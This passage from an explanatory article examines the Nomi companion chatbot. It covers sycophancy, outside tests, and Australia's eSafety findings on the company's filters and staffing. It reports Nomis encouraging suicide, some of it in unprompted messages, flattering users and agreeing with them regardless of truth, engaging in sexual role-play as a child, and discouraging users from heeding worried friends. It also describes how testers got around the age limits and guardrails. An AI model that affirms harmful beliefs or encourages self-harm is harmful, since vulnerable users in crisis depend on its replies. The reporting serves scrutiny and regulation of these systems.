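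The explanation is compatible with the cynical theory. A company can profit from a side effect it didn't plan, and if romance keeps users paying, there is little commercial reason to train it away. The tendency is also hard to reconcile with Cardinell's principle that users should decide how they interact with their companions. A user who has chosen a friend and keeps receiving love poems is not getting the interaction they chose. The Banner found that Nomis send sexy selfies on request and sometimes unprompted.

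### Sycophancy and the Nomi's judgment

In May 2026, Cardinell told Axios that the hardest problem in companion AI is still sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the truth. He said models have no "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them.

Training a model to be accepting can lead to sycophancy as well as the drift towards romance. Roose had encountered mild sycophancy on Hard Fork. He set up a group chat called "Roast Me" and invited his AI friends to insult him, but they struggled to be mean enough.

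Cardinell's remark is probably too strong as a description of the technology. A model that answers most factual questions correctly must contain a good deal of information about what is true. Sycophancy is often a failure to use that information when the user seems to want a different answer, though the result is the same for a user who needs to hear that they are wrong.

The remark is hard to reconcile with his position on self-harm. In 2024 he wanted to trust the Nomi to decide what a person in crisis needed. Such a person may believe that their family would be better off without them, and a model that affirms whatever users say would affirm that belief. Long-term memory could make this worse, because the app might store the belief as a fact about the user and bring it up again.

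Cardinell could reply that a Nomi can recognise distress and answer kindly without knowing whether the user's beliefs are true. That would justify the comforting reply, but his moral code also requires a Nomi to redirect some conversations, which it can't do without resisting the user. He may also have changed his mind in the two years between the interviews, a question Axios's short article does not cover. If he still holds both views, his account of sycophancy supports Newton, since a model that agrees by default needs a safeguard that does not depend on its agreement.

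Developers can train a companion to disagree. Sara Megan Kay told Axios that her AI husband, Jack, is generally agreeable but will tell her no. But a contrary companion can be no more truthful than a flattering one. It is harder to train a model to disagree when the user is wrong and only then. Customer feedback is a poor guide because users often enjoy agreement, and a company that depends on subscriptions can lose those who dislike being corrected.

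## What outside tests and Australia's regulator found

In February 2025, Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that two Nomis had encouraged the same man, Al Nowatzki, to kill himself. Nowatzki, who lives in Minnesota, was never at risk. He makes a podcast out of his conversations with chatbots, and he pushes the chatbots into absurd situations partly to "mark off the dangerous spots". He called his Nomi a "'yes-and' machine", after the rule in improvised theatre that an actor accepts whatever a partner proposes. This resembles the sycophancy Cardinell later described to Axios.

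### Nowatzki's two tests

Nowatzki had talked for about five months to a Nomi called Erin, which he had set up as a romantic partner with his wife's consent. He led it through a far-fetched story that included a love triangle and Erin's death. In late January he turned the story to his own death. Once he had made clear that he meant suicide, the Nomi agreed and gave him instructions. When he asked for encouragement, it told him to go ahead.

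The story itself might have caused this, because a dead character was still chatting in it and the model may have treated death as a plot development. Nowatzki also wondered whether the personality traits he had chosen had caused it. In early February he created a second Nomi, Crystal, left it on the default settings and talked about despair and suicidal thoughts. It recommended suicide methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets a Nomi send messages while the user is away, and the next day he found two messages from Crystal encouraging him to kill himself.

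Those two messages are the most troubling part of the case, because nobody was pressing the app when it sent them. They also weaken an argument Cardinell had made on Hard Fork, that a Nomi's memory of earlier chats helps it judge a crisis, because the app carried a suicidal plan over to the next day and supported it.

A deliberate test like this shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the tester picks the subject and keeps pushing. The second test is more informative because the first had already happened when Nowatzki decided to try again. If only one in a hundred conversations about suicidal despair went this way, he had a 1 percent chance of seeing it again, assuming he tried only once more. But two conversations with one man cannot give a reliable rate, and most chats on Nomi probably have nothing to do with suicide.

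Even a low rate of such replies could do serious harm. If 100,000 people used the app, 2 percent of them told a Nomi about suicidal thoughts in a year, and one in a hundred of those got a reply like the one Nowatzki got, that would be 20 people a year. These numbers are invented, because nobody outside the company has the real figures.

Other users had reported the problem before Nowatzki. Guo found several earlier complaints on the company's Discord server, an online forum for users. In November 2023, one user wrote that a Nomi had embraced the idea of a suicide pact. When the user pressed it, the Nomi backed down and told them not to kill themselves.

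### The company's replies

Nowatzki posted screenshots on Discord. A volunteer moderator took them down because of their subject and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket, he asked for a hard stop whenever a conversation turned to suicide, or at least a message giving the number of the American crisis line, 988. A support specialist answered that the company did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", though it also cared about suicide awareness. Nowatzki told Guo that he got no further answer and that he lost access to the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

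"Censorship" is a poor word here, since the company itself trained the Nomi. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from giving harmful replies. The specialist also didn't address the smaller of Nowatzki's two requests, a crisis-line number beside a reply, which would remove nothing from the reply itself.

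An unnamed representative gave Guo a better argument, writing that blocking words and refusing every sensitive conversation "have severe consequences of their own". The representative said the company's approach was to teach the AI to listen and care, with "a core prosocial motivation". Cardinell uses the same reasoning to defend replies in character, and it is partly persuasive as an objection to crude filters. But Nowatzki complained that the teaching had failed, and the representative did not explain what "prosocial" training consisted of.

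The representative added that "malicious users" could still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts", and that the company welcomed reports from well-meaning testers. That might explain the first test, with its months of strange fiction, but hardly the second, in which Nowatzki used the default settings and wrote about despair, as a person in real danger might. Cardinell did not answer Guo's detailed questions, including whether Nomi allows its chatbots to discuss suicide and whether it had any other safety measures.

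### The Conversation and Common Sense Media

Two months later, *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025) described a much wider failure. Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures in business information systems at the University of Sydney, wrote the article for The Conversation, where academics write for the public. He decided to run his own test after someone sent him extensive records of harmful Nomi chats. He signed up for the free version with a false birth date and a throwaway email address, gave his Nomi the profile of a minor and chose the settings for explicit role-play. In less than 90 minutes, he wrote, the Nomi took part in sexual role-play as a child, advised him on child abuse, encouraged suicide, supported an attack on other people and produced racist abuse.

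The company replied that all major language models "can be easily jailbroken", meaning that users can manipulate them into ignoring their safety training. It said The Conversation had refused its request for the evidence, so it concluded that the test was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". The editors responded that they had sent a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript to protect the author's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

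The company fairly complained that it could not trace the fault without the transcript, and readers cannot see how hard Ciriello pushed without it either. But the jailbreak explanation does not fit the beginning of his test. A jailbreak usually disguises a request that the system would refuse if made openly, and Ciriello had stated the character's age in its profile. A simple check of the profile could have ended the test before the first message. Nomi later told eSafety that it blocked certain keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating characters who appear to be minors. Either the company added this block after Ciriello's test, or the block missed a plainly stated age.

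Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, worked with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, on its own assessment, published at the end of April 2025. It tested apps from Nomi, Character.AI, Replika and Snapchat, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). Testers posed as teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that they easily got past age limits, drew out sexual exchanges with little effort and received suggestions that they harm themselves or others. The nonprofit rated the whole category of AI companions "Unacceptable" for minors.

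Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* also reports that when testers said their real friends were worried about how much they used a companion, the companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. When one tester showed signs of serious mental illness and proposed something dangerous, the AI encouraged it.

The published findings describe companion apps as a group, so most of them are not evidence against Nomi in particular. Common Sense Media was also supporting bills in California and New York to protect minors from companion chatbots, which gave it an interest in alarming results. Its testers are still useful witnesses to how much effort it took to get around the guardrails. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programs, said in Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators ban companion chatbots for kids* that it had been "all too easy", where there were any guardrails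 at all. He was responding to the claim that safety testers have to work hard to find loopholes.

Cardinell repeated to Mashable that Nomi is for adults only. In a statement that Egypt Independent carried, he supported stronger age checks as long as they "fully maintain user privacy and anonymity". Many common checks don't meet that condition because they require a passport or a selfie, which reveals the user's name or face. A separate firm can inspect the document and tell the app only that the user is over 18, but the user then has to trust that firm. Few reliable methods are left if "fully" means that nobody may learn who the user is.

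### What Nomi told the Australian regulator

Australia's regulator, eSafety, could ask companies about parts of their apps that outside testers could not see. According to its announcement, its October 2025 notices went to Glimpse AI, Character.AI and two smaller companies, Chai and Chub AI, and a company that failed to answer faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Glimpse.AI (Nomi) compliance* (2026) dates the publication of the findings to March 23, 2026. The findings cover July to September 2025, several months after the tests by Nowatzki and Ciriello.

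None of Nomi's seven employees worked specifically on trust and safety, which covers moderation and the handling of abuse. The company said that staff spent time on it as part of their other duties, so nobody's main job was to follow up a report like Nowatzki's. Chai reported the equivalent of six and a half people working on trust and safety, and Character.AI reported 37.

Nomi did not direct users to sources of help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. For image requests, it told users to stop and kept the details for later red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. For ordinary chat, the company relied on the language model. It told eSafety that recognising a user's feelings was "intrinsically learned" in training, and that a well-trained model does this better than a separate tool.

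The company's answers about its filters show how far it took this view. eSafety asked whether each model had tools to check what users typed and what the model produced. Nomi probably had six models, so each 17 percent in the table would represent one model.

| Material | Models with no input check | Models with no output check, in the findings' main text | Models with no output check, in the description of the chart |
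|---|---|---|---|
| New child sexual exploitation and abuse material | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Self-harm | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Pornography | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The last two columns contradict each other on self-harm and pornography. For each topic, the two figures add up to 100 percent, so the regulator probably swapped the models that had checks with those that did not. The findings do not show which version is right. If the main text is correct, one model lacked an output check for self-harm, and if the chart is correct, five did.

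The input figures have no such problem, and they matter more for a person in crisis. Nomi's proprietary model, which probably handled the conversation, was among those without an input check for self-harm. A user who typed a suicidal message therefore depended on the Nomi alone to understand it and reply well, which it had failed to do in Nowatzki's tests.

The company said thousands of volunteers tried its proprietary model before release, partly to look for problems with self-harm and child abuse material, and that it held back models that failed red-teaming on self-harm. It also used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to look for both kinds of material during fine-tuning. But it did not red-team every model it used, and volunteers who like the app are more likely to notice that a Nomi has become dull than to test it the way Ciriello did.

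Nomi could not say how accurate its filters were. It no longer recorded error rates for some of them and had never known the rates for others. The outside tests did not establish how often something harmful gets through, and without those rates Nomi could not have said either.

The regulator also criticised what Nomi did after detecting child abuse material. A user who repeatedly tried to generate such material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for something unlawful. Nomi did not warn these users that they might be committing a crime, and it did not say that it reported them to the police or to the American center that collects such reports. Its terms of service mentioned unlawful and pornographic material but did not specifically forbid generating child abuse material or instructions for self-harm.

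Age checks were weak at all four companies. Nomi permanently banned or suspended users it found to be under 18, but it relied on app-store ratings and users' own statements to keep minors out. Apple's rating blocked a download only if a parent had turned on parental controls. According to Ciriello, Google's store listed Nomi for ages 12 and up in April 2025, when Cardinell was describing it as strictly for adults.

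Few Australian children seem to have used Nomi. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 0.3 percent had ever tried it. That would be about 7,500 children nationwide, but the estimate is based on roughly six children in the sample, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

### User reports and promised improvements

Nomi confirmed four reports of rule-breaking material worldwide in the three months, two about self-harm and two about child sexual exploitation or abuse. It received none about pornography. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation or abuse and 3,164 about pornography.

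The difference in size between the two apps could explain the gap. Character.AI had about 425 times as many downloads as Nomi in early 2025. At Character.AI's rate of reports per download, Nomi would have had one or two reports about self-harm and three or four about child abuse material, which is roughly what it had.

Such counts also miss most of what they are meant to measure. No one else sees a user's conversation with a Nomi, and a user who wanted forbidden material will not complain about receiving it. Someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to file a report. The figures include only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its terms, which did not specifically prohibit self-harm instructions. The absence of pornography reports probably means little more than that adults on Nomi did not object to sexual content.

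Nomi's answers to the notice count against it, but the notice itself is no proof of poor conduct. eSafety chose the four services because they were among the most popular AI companions with Australian children, and it cautioned that the choice did not in itself indicate its level of concern about them. Companies that received no notice may be better or worse.

After the notice, Nomi added a hidden instruction to every character's settings to reject child abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm. The regulator, eSafety, also lists Nomi among the companies that had made or planned improvements, in Nomi's case to age assurance and the detection of both kinds of material. eSafety quotes Nomi's promise as "implementing further age assurance functionality", with no method or date.

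The hidden instruction is easy to add and a real improvement on having none. It adds text to the model's input before each reply, and models generally follow such text. But the result still depends on how the model applies the instruction, and a long role-play can lead the model to act against it. Better detection could catch such mistakes, provided it covers the conversation model.

Another allegation dates from the period that the findings cover. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041*, which combines the Nowatzki and Ciriello cases, refers to a separate entry from September 2025 in which a Nomi allegedly directed an Australian user to stab their father. That entry rests on a single report and, like the two earlier cases, is evidence that such incidents can happen but little evidence of how often they do.

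### Current age and crisis policies

Nomi's minimum age is still 18, and its App Store page now carries an 18+ rating. According to eSafety's guide to the app, sign-up still depends on the age users give, and users can still turn on the proactive messages.

Australian law has since become stricter. Codes that took effect on March 9, 2026 require companion chatbots to provide crisis information and either prevent sexually explicit content or use proper age checks. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, many times what ZoomInfo estimates Glimpse AI earns in a year. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter checks for adult apps in Australia. These may keep some children from downloading Nomi on an iPhone, but Ciriello ran his test in a web browser, which an app store does not control.

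New York was the first of two U.S. states to regulate how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users, and California followed on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. On Hard Fork, Cardinell saw "a good argument" for a separate notice, but California's requirement also covers what the chatbot writes.

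The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the bill that created these rules, requires companies to publish details of the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Nomi is a companion chatbot sold in the United States, so the rules presumably apply to it. The regulator's guide links to Nomi's privacy policy, terms of service, complaints policy and support page, but not to a crisis protocol. Nomi may have published one elsewhere, since the guide lists only selected pages for families.

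Nearly a dozen states now have such laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. None sets a point at which a company must end the conversation. A Nomi could therefore still answer a suicidal user warmly and in character, as Cardinell wants, as long as the company also shows the crisis notice and the reply does not encourage suicide. In California, users can sue a company that breaks the rules, so enforcement does not depend on the state's attorney general alone.
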